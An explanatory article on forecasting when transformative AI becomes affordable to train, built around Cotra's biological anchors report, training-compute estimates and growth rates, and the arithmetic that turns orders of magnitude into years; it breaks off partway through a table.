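# Uncertainty about the compute needed for transformative AI, and what it does to forecast dates

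## Forecasting AI by comparing the compute needed with the compute available

Compute-based forecasting is a way of estimating when artificial intelligence will reach some very high level of ability. The forecaster estimates how much computation it would take to train a system with that ability, and how much developers will be able to use for training in each coming year. The forecast date is the first year in which developers will have enough computation to train the system.

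Forecasters usually estimate the compute needed for transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Some instead estimate the compute needed for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the cognitive tasks that people do.

The best-known forecast of when transformative AI (TAI) will be affordable to train is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, usually called Bio Anchors, a draft report she wrote in 2020 while working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra asked when an AI project could first obtain enough compute to train a "transformative model", meaning one model whose many running copies would change the world's course at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A 2022 summary by Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks trends in AI, splits her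 question into how much compute the training would take with the algorithms of 2020 and how likely it is that someone could pay for that much in a given year. The exact definition of TAI probably has little effect on the answer, since the summary suggests that Cotra would have used the same estimates of the compute needed under a somewhat different definition.

### The units

Compute is the field's word for computation. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single calculation such as an addition or multiplication. FLOP/s, which is easily confused with FLOP, is the number of these operations a machine performs each second. The size of a training run is given in total FLOP, and the speed of a chip or a brain in FLOP/s.

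Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how the institute arrives at its figures, estimates the compute used to train OpenAI's image model iGPT-L. OpenAI reported that the training took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on a single V100 chip, though the work was spread over many chips. A V100 performs at most 125 trillion FLOP/s in the number format that Epoch AI assumes. Chips in real training runs fall well short of their peak because they sit idle while data arrives from memory or from other chips, so Epoch AI assumes that this run achieved 30% of it. Multiplying 2,500 days by 86,400 seconds per day, 125 trillion FLOP/s and 0.3 gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

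A developer trains a model by giving it examples and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that set how strongly its parts connect, after each attempt. Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), describes this as "a massive amount of trial-and-error". By the rule of thumb in Epoch AI's guide, training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or a fragment of one), while running the finished model takes about two. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, so it needs about 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP to process a token. Training it took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, according to Epoch AI's table of training runs, which is enough to run the finished model over nearly 900 billion tokens. The forecasts discussed here concern training compute, because a model must be trained before anyone can run it.

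Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Cotra based her estimate of it mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, according to a passage of hers quoted in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Hernandez and Brown retrained image classifiers until each matched the performance of AlexNet, the leading network of 2012. The best design of 2019 used about 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet had, so the compute needed halved roughly every 16 months.

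Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference year. Astral Codex Ten, using numbers that John Crox took from Epoch's data in 2025, estimates that training compute grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3.0-fold, so effective compute grows about 10.7-fold a year.

### The comparison

Write R for the requirement with 2020 algorithms, C(t) for the training compute that a developer can afford in year t, and A(t) for the gain in efficiency since 2020. Effective compute is

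E(t) = C(t) × A(t),

and the forecast date is the first year in which E(t) ≥ R. One could equally leave algorithms out of the supply and let the requirement fall over time, to R / A(t); the date comes out the same. Fixing the algorithms of a stated year is only bookkeeping, but a reader who forgets it will misread the figures. Someone who puts the requirement at 10³⁰ FLOP with 2020 algorithms is not predicting that anyone will ever perform 10³⁰ operations to train a model.

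C(t) depends on how much a developer will spend and how much compute a dollar buys. Karnofsky makes the comparison in dollars. He considers a model ten times the size of a human brain, learning tasks on which each attempt takes days, weeks or months of thinking. In 2021 the training would have cost something like a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. Cotra projected that computing would get cheaper as hardware and software improved, and that laboratories' budgets could grow to a trillion dollars and beyond. Her forecast depends on when a laboratory's budget would cover the cost of training.

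Nobody knows R, so Cotra used a probability distribution over it. The chance of TAI by a given year is then roughly the share of that distribution below the effective compute affordable by that year. Her median forecast for TAI was about 2050.

Epoch AI's summary gives several reasons for focusing on compute, even though a model also needs data and ideas. Many of the designs that succeeded in the deep-learning era were decades old and became competitive only once researchers had more compute to run them on. Training compute had grown by a factor of about ten billion since 2010, which is far larger than a 44-fold gain in efficiency. Research on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it, suggests that more compute brings predictable improvement. Compute is also more practical to work with because, unlike algorithms, it has a standard unit.

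Karnofsky worries that TAI could be delayed even after compute becomes plentiful, because money for chips does not by itself supply researchers, experiments, or a way of giving a model an enormous number of tries at a task such as doing science. TAI could also arrive earlier than the calculation suggests. Training one giant model is, as Epoch AI points out, an unusually brute-force route, and a cleverer one could be open sooner, so the year in which the giant model becomes affordable is something like a soft upper bound. The calculation estimates when compute stops being the obstacle, which is the date of TAI only if compute was the main obstacle.

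### Why forecasters count in factors of ten

An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. That is 68 times as much as GPT-3, or 1.8 orders of magnitude more.

Forecasters write the compute requirement as a power of ten partly for brevity, but more importantly because it makes errors easier to compare. They estimate the requirement by multiplying uncertain quantities, such as the speed of a brain in FLOP/s and the number of seconds it spends learning. If one quantity is too low by a factor of ten and another by a factor of a hundred, the product is too low by a factor of a thousand. With exponents, these errors add (1 + 2 = 3), so it is easy to see how much each one contributes.

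An ordinary plus-or-minus is also useless over such a range. The lowest and highest of Cotra's central estimates are about 10²⁸ and 10⁴¹ FLOP. Their ordinary average is 5 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, half the larger estimate, because the smaller one has almost no effect on it. Averaging the exponents counts both estimates equally and gives 34.5, or about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

The supply of compute also grows multiplicatively. If it rises by the same factor each year, it takes as long to get from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP as from 10³⁴ to 10³⁵, although the second step adds ten billion times as many operations. The date therefore depends on how many factors of ten separate the supply from the requirement.

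### How large training runs are now

Selected entries from Epoch AI's table show how far the supply has moved, before any allowance for better algorithms:

| Model | Developer | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Orders of magnitude relative to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | University of Toronto | September 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | −5.8 |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | −2.2 |
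| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 0 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | +1.8 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | +3.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | +3.2 |

Grok 3 was the first model in Epoch AI's data to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the largest known training run was still Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If algorithms improved threefold in each of the five years between 2020 and Grok 4, that run comes to about 10²⁹ FLOP of effective compute relative to 2020.

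The record may well be out of date. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and fourteen more months at that pace would have produced a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because the exact figure for most frontier models is often proprietary, according to the background note to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a question on whether anyone will train a model with at least 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027.

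A new flagship model does not necessarily take more compute than the last. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI got better results from a smaller model by putting more effort into post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on a large body of data. That comparison covers only the final training run, and GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 if one includes the experiments that led up to it.

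Epoch AI grades its compute estimates by confidence. "Confident" estimates should be accurate within a factor of 3 in either direction, "Likely" ones within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" ones within a factor of 30. Epoch AI's guide uses GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, because the figure depends on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the run. The table above lists 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP for GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI's separate list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP gives 6.4 × 10²⁵, less than a third as much.

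When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI infers training compute from benchmark scores. In a test on models whose compute it knew, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI does not use the method for "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, which do a lot of extra computation while answering. It lists no compute estimate for either model and says only that they probably exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP. For a closed model from 2026, it therefore seems reasonable to assume an uncertainty of at least a factor of 30 in either direction. That range spans about three orders of magnitude, which is too wide for ranking companies but still much narrower than the range of opinion about how much compute transformative AI needs.

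### Three meanings of "twelve orders of magnitude"

People discussing Bio Anchors often cite twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion, and they use the figure for three different things.

Sometimes a number of orders of magnitude describes the gap between the compute developers have used and the compute needed. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP and the middle of Cotra's distribution is about 10³⁵, so developers in 2020 were about twelve orders of magnitude short, or 11.5 using the more exact figure for GPT-3. Astral Codex Ten's phrase "crossing twelve orders of magnitude" refers to this gap. The gap shrinks as the available compute grows. By the rough conversion above, Grok 4 had already closed 5.6 of the 11.5 orders of magnitude in effective compute.

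Daniel Kokotajlo's *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021) imagines that researchers keep the ideas of 2020 but receive a trillion times more compute to try them with. The thought experiment is a way to judge whether the compute requirement is really as high as Bio Anchors assumes, and it doesn't forecast how much compute will be available. Karnofsky cites it for the point that Bio Anchors assumes a truly massive amount of computation and that less could easily be enough. A trillion times GPT-3's training compute is 3 × 10³⁵ FLOP, close to the middle of Cotra's distribution for the compute needed, so the imagined increase is easy to confuse with the estimated gap between GPT-3 and transformative AI.

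The figure can also describe a disagreement about the requirement itself. Suppose one forecaster thinks that training TAI takes about as much computation as a human brain performs while growing up, which Cotra, after some adjustment, put at around 10²⁸ FLOP. Another thinks it takes as much as all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons evolved, around 10⁴¹ FLOP. Their estimates differ by thirteen orders of magnitude, even if they agree on every chip price, every budget and the future of algorithmic progress. Building more data centres helps settle their disagreement only once supply passes the lower estimate and they can see whether TAI appears.

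A very uncertain estimate of the compute needed for transformative AI can still help forecast its date, because the compute available grows exponentially. If two forecasters agree about the compute available but differ by a factor of a trillion about the compute needed, their dates need not be proportionally far apart. The number of years between them depends on how fast the available compute grows.

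## Why estimates of the compute requirement span so many orders of magnitude

Nobody has trained a transformative model, so nobody can measure the compute requirement R directly. In Bio Anchors, Cotra estimated it in six ways, each starting from a quantity in biology that she calls an anchor. The medians of the six estimates span thirteen orders of magnitude, and each estimate has a wide spread of its own. Cotra told Daniel Filan on his podcast, AXRP, that her combined estimate covered about 22 orders of magnitude.

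Three of the estimates, which Cotra calls the neural network anchors, come from a single formula and differ in only one input. The genome anchor uses the same formula with a far smaller model. For the lifetime and evolution anchors, she instead estimated the amount of computation done in nature.

### The formula for training compute

For a neural network, Cotra writes the requirement as

R = F × H × K × P^α.

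F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second, the time it takes to process as much data as a person processes in one second. A language model processes three or four words in that time. P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of data points needed to train a model of that size. H is the effective horizon length, the amount of experience (in subjective seconds) the model needs before one training signal shows whether it did well. Each data point therefore lasts H subjective seconds and takes F × H FLOP to process.

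Cotra put F at about 10¹⁶. She started from a colleague's estimate that the human brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is itself uncertain by a couple of orders of magnitude, and multiplied it by ten. The factor of ten combines two guesses. A transformative model might not need to do everything a brain does, which could lower the requirement by one order of magnitude, but the things people build tend to be a couple of orders of magnitude less efficient than their natural counterparts. In the interview, she gave the example of eyes, which are smaller than cameras, take fewer resources to make and have many more megapixels.

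Cotra then derived P from F. Networks in 2020 typically used between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter for each output. She guessed that a transformative model would produce between one output every ten seconds and ten outputs a second, because people speak about 2.5 words a second and the fastest video-game players react in about a tenth of a second. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a model with F = 10¹⁶ would have between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. She chose a central value of 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly less than the number of synapses in a human brain. She leaned towards the lower end because models with fewer parameters need less data, which gives researchers a reason to keep P small.

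K and α describe how the need for data grows with the size of a network. Cotra treats both as uncertain, but in one worked example she uses K = 1,700 and α = 0.8. With those values a model of 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points, or roughly two per parameter. If each data point lasts one subjective second, training takes

10¹⁶ × 1 × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ = 6.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

If each data point lasts a year, or about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, training takes 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP. That is 7.5 orders of magnitude more than if each lasted one second, with the same model size and number of data points.

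The estimate of the brain's speed, F, affects the compute requirement, R, both directly and through the number of parameters, P. Raising F tenfold also raises P tenfold, and ten times as many parameters need about 6.3 times as many data points, so R rises about 63-fold, or 1.8 orders of magnitude. Cotra told Filan that the brain's FLOP/s was the most important input to get right, since it affects every anchor, and that horizon length came next.

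Adding 0.1 to the exponent α roughly doubles the data needed for 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. The curve has to fit the networks that researchers have already trained, so K has to fall when α rises, and the curve extends only about 3.2 orders of magnitude beyond the size of GPT-3. If K stayed the same, the same change in α would multiply the data by 28.

### How long one data point lasts

Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty and thought any value from one second to several years was plausible. She gave Filan several examples of a data point. For a language model, it might be a single word, followed by feedback on how well the model predicted it. A data point could also be a ten-minute game of StarCraft that ends in a win or a loss, or an hour of work on a mathematics problem before checking the answer at the back of the book. For an animal under natural selection, it is more like a lifetime,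 which ends with or without offspring.

She divided the possibilities into three ranges and gave equal probability to each factor of ten within a range. Short horizons run from 1 second to 1,000 seconds (17 minutes), with a median of 32 seconds. Medium horizons run from 1,000 seconds to a million seconds (12 days), with a median of 8.8 hours, and long horizons run from 12 days to 32 years, with a median of one year. The corresponding medians for R are about 10³¹, 3 × 10³⁴ and 10³⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI gives 10³² for short horizons and 10³⁷ for long ones, probably because of rounding. Only H differs between the three anchors, and it rises by three orders of magnitude at each step, so the medians for R should too. Values near 3 × 10³¹, 3 × 10³⁴ and 3 × 10³⁷ would fit both sets of figures.

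Cotra's argument for a long horizon starts from how quickly people learn. Professional StarCraft players train for a few years, but DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its StarCraft system, on 400,000 subjective years of play. GPT-3 learned from 300 billion tokens, which would take a person about 3,000 years to read. Cotra thought a model able to transform the economy by itself would need to learn new jobs or new fields of research about as efficiently as people do.

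She doubted that researchers could write such an efficient learning algorithm by hand. She expected them instead to train a model until it became good at learning (meta-learning). Evolution did something similar with animals over hundreds of millions of generations, and the average generation probably lasted months or years. If it takes that long to tell a slightly better learner from a slightly worse one, each data point has to last that long too.

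Meta-learning had achieved little by 2020, and Cotra used the formula to suggest why. She considered a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does, assuming a horizon of one hour, F = 10¹¹ and about 3 × 10⁹ parameters, which puts its size between a bee's brain and a mouse's. Training it would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost about $200 million at 2020 prices. She called it unsurprising that nobody had spent that much on something with so little commercial value.

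H could also turn out to be much shorter, for several reasons. People can reward a model for steps likely to help later, much as adults praise children for doing homework. Developers can train a model on short steps of reasoning and then chain them together. Skill over short periods may be enough to succeed at a longer task. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 played strongly with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about twenty, because its fast and precise fighting made up for mediocre strategy.

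A real training run would probably mix data points with different horizons, which makes the average horizon hard to guess. If just 1% of the data needed a horizon of a year and the rest took a second each, the average would still be more than three and a half days. Cotra also tried a model in which a fraction q of the data has a horizon of one second, the same fraction of what remains has a horizon of ten seconds, and so on up to a billion seconds. With q = 0.8 the effective horizon is about 15 minutes, and with q = 0.2 it is about 4.4 years. Nobody knows the right value of q, and moving between these two values changes R by about five orders of magnitude.

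A long horizon may also make the training impossible to finish. With H at one year, 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points amount to 650 trillion years of experience. The model would have to run thousands of times faster than a person and process huge numbers of data points in parallel. Cotra told Filan that such parallel processing is often possible in existing systems. She said that with 100 million data points, the most effective approach may be to process 100,000 at a time in 1,000 successive steps. She was unsure whether parallel processing would work for the longest horizons.

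Later work casts some doubt on how H enters the formula. In 2023 experiments on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, only part of the data requirement grew in proportion to the horizon, while the rest depended on the task. Multiplying the whole requirement by H would then overstate how much data long horizons require, although the experiments left out the added difficulty of learning from rare rewards. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a later review, concludes that using the hypothesis to predict training compute is "quite hard", but that it may still offer qualitative insights.

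Effective horizon length is the amount of experience behind each training signal. It is easy to confuse with the time horizon reported by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Astral Codex Ten uses METR's results to argue that the short-horizon, or "seconds", anchor is ruled out, since AI systems already do most tasks that take people seconds. But that anchor concerns the experience behind each training signal, not the length of tasks a model can complete. If a model trained mainly to predict the next word can now complete hour-long tasks, that is some evidence that short-horizon training carries over to longer work. This would favour the short-horizon anchor, unless later training on long tasks produced most of the ability.

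### The genome and lifetime anchors

The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, far less than an adult brain seems to store, yet it guides the development of a brain that can learn. For the genome anchor, Cotra set P at 7.5 × 10⁸, one parameter for each byte, and kept F at 10¹⁶. She took H to average about five years, because natural selection gives feedback roughly once a generation. The median requirement is about 3 × 10³³ FLOP, more than four orders of magnitude below the long-horizon figure. Most of the difference comes from the model's smaller size. With 400,000 times fewer parameters, it needs about 4.5 orders of magnitude fewer data points.

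Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design such a model, because each parameter would have to be used in millions of operations per second. She found the genome more useful as a hint about how much long-horizon data an ordinary network would need. There was evidence against even this reading. A mouse's genome is about the same size as a human's, so the same reasoning implies that training a mouse-like model to learn video games would have cost between $2 million and $3 million. Researchers could easily have afforded that, but they had tried and failed to build models that learn complex new skills within minutes.

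The simpler lifetime anchor starts from a brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, for a total of 10²⁴ FLOP. That is only about ten times what DeepMind used to train AlphaStar in 2019. Cotra multiplied the brain's total by 1,000 to get a median of about 10²⁷ FLOP, and described the size of the adjustment as somewhat arbitrary.

She had several reasons for the adjustment. Existing systems needed far more experience than one human lifetime provides. GPT-3 needed about 100 lifetimes of reading and AlphaStar 10,000 lifetimes of play. Babies may also be born with useful expectations about faces, language and physical objects, which a model would have to acquire during training. The adjustment is bigger than the factor of ten she applied to F partly because human technology compares worse with nature on manufacturing cost than on energy use. Paul Christiano, one of her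 technical advisers, had briefly investigated the gap and put it at three to five orders of magnitude for manufacturing cost and one to three for energy use.

### The evolution anchor and its revisions

For the evolution anchor, Cotra estimated how much computation nervous systems have performed since the first neurons appeared, about 600 million years ago. She rounded that period to 10¹⁶ seconds. She assumed that the average ancestor was about as capable as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10⁴ FLOP/s, and that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. Together they would perform 10²⁵ FLOP each second, so the total is

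10¹⁶ s × 10²⁵ FLOP/s = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Human brains add little to the sum. Seven billion people at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each come to 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, which is less than the nematodes contribute. For most of evolutionary history there were also few people or none. Astral Codex Ten puts this anchor at 10⁴⁵ FLOP, but the derivation in Cotra's report gives 10⁴¹.

Cotra adjusted the centre of the lifetime estimate but left the evolution estimate unchanged, a choice she described as "an easy fudge". She thought researchers could probably improve on evolution, for example by using smaller populations and clearer tests of ability. But she might also have undercounted what evolution did by leaving out the precursors of neurons and the workings of DNA in very simple animals.

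*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a draft by Ahuja and Schmidt from a 2023 mentorship programme, estimates the total from energy. Erdil had earlier calculated how much computation all the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun could power at the Landauer limit, the theoretical minimum energy that computation requires. Because life is far less efficient than that, Ahuja and Schmidt instead used the efficiency of the human brain, which gave an upper bound of 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, and that of the whole human body, which gave 2 × 10⁴⁰. They consider both bounds conservative because they expect most organisms to compute less efficiently than people do.

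The new bounds are four to six orders of magnitude below Erdil's, but they hardly change Cotra's anchor, because her central estimate is at most five times higher than the lower bound. The calculation is also not fully independent of hers, because working out the brain's FLOP per unit of energy requires an estimate of its FLOP/s.

An objection from Nuño Sempere could matter much more. Cotra counted only the computation inside nervous systems. Rerunning evolution would also require simulating the world those nervous systems respond to, just as a program that learns Go needs a board to play on. Ahuja and Schmidt set out to estimate the compute this would take but found it hard to make progress.

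The extra compute needed depends on how detailed the simulated environment has to be. Suppose the simulation uses another 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s for the environment, which would raise Cotra's total by less than half. That is almost 10¹² FLOP/s for each ten-metre square of the Earth's surface, about as much as a high-end graphics card provides, but only 4,000 FLOP/s for each of the 10²¹ nematodes. Providing even a tenth of a graphics card per nematode would raise the requirement by about seven orders of magnitude, to 10⁴⁸ FLOP.

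Cotra had considered the environment and expected it to take less compute than the model. Supplying text, code and images takes almost no computation, and she understood that a video game takes roughly as much compute as the AI system playing it. This reasoning is more convincing for the other anchors than for a literal rerun of evolution, so Sempere's objection matters mainly to people who treat 10⁴¹ FLOP as almost certainly enough.

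### How Cotra combined the estimates

For the lifetime and evolution anchors, Cotra used distributions with a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude, based on her beliefs about algorithmic progress. If such a distribution were symmetrical, there would be roughly a one-in-three chance that the truth lay more than five orders of magnitude from the centre. But her lifetime distribution has a longer upper tail, in case learning as efficiently as a child proves too hard, and her evolution distribution has a longer lower tail, in case researchers can do better than natural selection.

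She then gave each anchor a weight, which is her probability that it best describes the smallest amount of compute that would be enough:

| Anchor | Basis | Median requirement (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Brain computation over 32 years, times 1,000 | 10²⁷ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Network with F = 10¹⁶, 1 second to 17 minutes per data point | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | One parameter per byte of the genome, 1 to 32 years per data point | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
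| Medium horizon | Network with F = 10¹⁶, 17 minutes to 12 days per data point | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Network with F = 10¹⁶, 12 days to 32 years per data point | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | All the anchors are too low | Above the evolution anchor | 10% |

Epoch AI's summary swaps two of the weights, with 15% for short horizons and 20% for long ones.

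The anchors that require less compute than the medium-horizon anchor have a combined weight of 35%, and adding the medium-horizon anchor brings the total to 65%. The median of Cotra's distribution therefore falls among the medium-horizon estimates, near 10³⁵ FLOP. She worked partly from the top down, judging that there was a 90% chance that the amount of compute in the evolution anchor or less would be enough, and an 80% chance for the long-horizon anchor. She could see how someone might lower the 80% to about a third, but not much further.

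Cotra told Filan that choosing the weights was the "most subjective and fraught part" of the work, and most of the criticism she received was about that choice. Some critics thought the lifetime anchor would work, while others thought nothing smaller than the evolution anchor would. When she tried giving all the anchors equal weight, the median date hardly changed. This is expected, because the middle of the six medians in the table lies between the genome and medium-horizon figures. Astral Codex Ten makes a similar point that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out.

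But the weights affect the median less than any other part of the distribution. Equal weights gave quite different probabilities of TAI within five or ten years, because those probabilities depend heavily on the anchors with the lowest compute requirements. The median's stability therefore gives little reason to trust estimates of whether TAI could arrive soon.

The 10% for "none of these" covers the possibility that even evolution's total compute would be too little. Cotra thought 25% would be defensible but could not see how to defend 50%. If evolution ran at 10²⁵ FLOP per second, AlphaStar's training run equals about a hundredth of a second of evolution. If researchers could do no better than evolution's efficiency, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons. Cotra could not estimate how much more compute would be needed if evolution's total were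 too little, so she assumed that TAI would not arrive this century in that case.

She also removed some probability from the low end. Training AlphaStar took about 10²³ FLOP and cost roughly $1 million. If that much compute could produce a transformative model, she argued, some company would have trained one already, or would at least have built systems with a huge economic effect. She cut the probability below 10²³ FLOP to about zero, reduced it by steadily less with each factor of ten up to 10²⁷, and left it unchanged above that.

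The change removed about 30% of the probability from the lifetime anchor, 10% from the short-horizon anchor and less than 5% from each of the others. It also raised the lifetime anchor's median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a later forecasting model, includes a similar adjustment because training runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP had not produced TAI.

The argument is sensible but not rigorous. Cotra defined the requirement as the compute that would be enough if researchers had two to five years to work out how to use it. Companies in 2020 could afford 10²³ FLOP many times over, but they could not use a training method that nobody had yet worked out. A partial cut is therefore easier to justify than a complete one.

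Only a few of the numbers behind the distribution are measurements. Biologists know the size of the genome, and AI researchers have recorded how much data and compute existing models used. The brain's FLOP/s, the number of nematodes in the distant past and the data needs of networks much larger than GPT-3 are extrapolations. The horizon length, the tenfold and thousandfold adjustments for human engineering, the spreads of five orders of magnitude and the probability weights are Cotra's judgments. Horizon length alone covers nine orders of magnitude, so most of the range would remain even if the brain's FLOP/s were known exactly.

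### Checking the estimates against animal brains

Cotra also looked for evidence that her estimates were far off. Her framework implied that the models of 2020 should be somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice, which did not seem obviously wrong to her. If the true requirement were about ten orders of magnitude higher than she estimated, those models should have been nowhere near the abilities of even a fruit fly, whose brain is 100 times smaller than a bee's. If it were ten orders lower, they should have been as capable as primates or large birds.

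The check compares model sizes. The compute requirement, R, grows with almost the square of model size, so an error of ten orders of magnitude in R corresponds to an error of five or six orders of magnitude in model size. That is roughly the difference in size between an insect's brain and a primate's, and it should be visible in what models can do.

However, the comparison relies on the formula's relation between model size and data. It could show that a transformative model must be much larger or smaller than Cotra assumed, but it provides little evidence about whether a model of a given size needs more data than she thought. It is also very coarse, because a margin of ten orders of magnitude in each direction is almost as wide as the whole distribution.

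An Open Philanthropy intern attempted a more precise comparison in *How does bee learning compare with machine learning*. Both bees and neural networks can learn to recognise new kinds of image from only a few examples, and the intern compared the compute each used. The intern made many approximations and found that the networks appeared to match the bees with about 1,000 times less compute. A reader added that known techniques, such as storing a network's numbers with less precision, could cut the compute by at least another factor of ten with little loss of accuracy.

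Cotra assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as much compute as a human brain, so the result for bees differs from her adjustment by four orders of magnitude. If the same ratio held for a transformative model, R would fall by about seven orders of magnitude. A single image-classification task is weak evidence for such a large change, especially since a bee's brain also has to control flight, find food and navigate home.

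## How orders of magnitude turn into years

If the result for bees held for a transformative model, the compute requirement would fall by about seven orders of magnitude. To convert such a change into years, a forecaster also needs to know how fast effective compute grows.

Suppose developers have effective compute E₀ today and it grows by the same factor, g, every year. After t years they have E₀ × gᵗ, and they reach the requirement R when

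E₀ × gᵗ = R.

Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for t gives the number of years to wait:

t = log₁₀(R / E₀) ÷ log₁₀(g).

The first logarithm is the gap between the compute needed and the compute available, in orders of magnitude. The second is the number of orders of magnitude that effective compute gains in a year. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it gains one order of magnitude a year, so the wait in years equals the gap in orders of magnitude.

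GPT-3, released in May 2020, was trained with 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. If transformative AI requires 10³⁵ FLOP, which is near the middle of Cotra's distribution, the gap is 11.5 orders of magnitude. If training compute grows 10.7-fold a year, it gains 1.03 orders of magnitude a year and closes the gap in 11.2 years, during 2031. At 3.6-fold a year, it gains only 0.56 orders a year and takes 20.7 years, until 2041. Cotra's median of about 2050 is later than both dates, partly because she expected growth to slow.

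Now suppose the requirement turns out to be k orders of magnitude higher. That adds k to the first logarithm, so it delays the date by

k ÷ log₁₀(g) years.

The starting point, E₀, has dropped out, so a tenfold increase in the requirement delays the forecast date by the same amount whether the forecaster starts counting from GPT-3 or from Grok 4. A tenfold decrease makes the date earlier by that amount.

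Errors in estimates of the compute supply convert to years in the same way. A factor-of-30 uncertainty in a closed model's training compute is about 1.5 orders of magnitude. That equals 1.4 years of growth if effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, and 2.7 years if it grows 3.6-fold.

### Twelve orders of magnitude at different growth rates

According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. It gives the same figure for Tom Davidson's Takeoff Speeds model, a 2023 forecast that extends Bio Anchors by allowing AI to speed up AI research. In the original interactive version of Davidson's model, effective compute grew more slowly, by about 2.5-fold a year. Astral Codex Ten derives the 10.7-fold figure from Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI's trends as of early 2025 imply slightly faster growth of at least 12-fold a year, with training compute growing four- to fivefold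 and algorithms improving threefold.

Growth of 30-fold a year in effective compute is hypothetical. It would require, for example, training compute to grow fivefold and algorithmic efficiency sixfold each year.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Origin of the rate | Orders of magnitude gained per year | Years to cross twelve orders (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | Davidson's original interactive model | 0.40 | 30 |
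| 3.6× | Growth expected by Cotra and Davidson | 0.56 | 22 |
| 10.7× | Estimate from Epoch AI's data | 1.03 | 11.7 |
| 12× | Epoch AI's trends, early 2025 | 1.08 | 11 |
| 30× | Hypothetical | 1.48 | 8 |

The figure of 3.6 in the table is the yearly growth in effective compute, which includes gains from algorithms. It is easy to misread because Astral Codex Ten reports the same figure for yearly growth in training compute alone.

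Differences between slow growth rates matter much more than differences between fast ones. Going from 2.5-fold to 3.6-fold annual growth shortens the time to cover twelve orders of magnitude by more than eight years, while going from 10.7-fold to 12-fold shortens it by about six months. Even going from 12-fold to 30-fold shortens it by only three years.

The same arithmetic converts Cotra's anchors into years after GPT-3, shown in the table below. For the lifetime anchor, the table uses 10²⁸ FLOP, the median she reached after cutting the low end of the distribution.

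| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Orders of magnitude above GPT-3 | Years at 3.6× (arithmetic) | Years at 10.7× (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 4.5 | 8.1 | 4.4 |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 7.5 | 13.5 | 7.3 |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10.0 | 18.0 | 9.7 |
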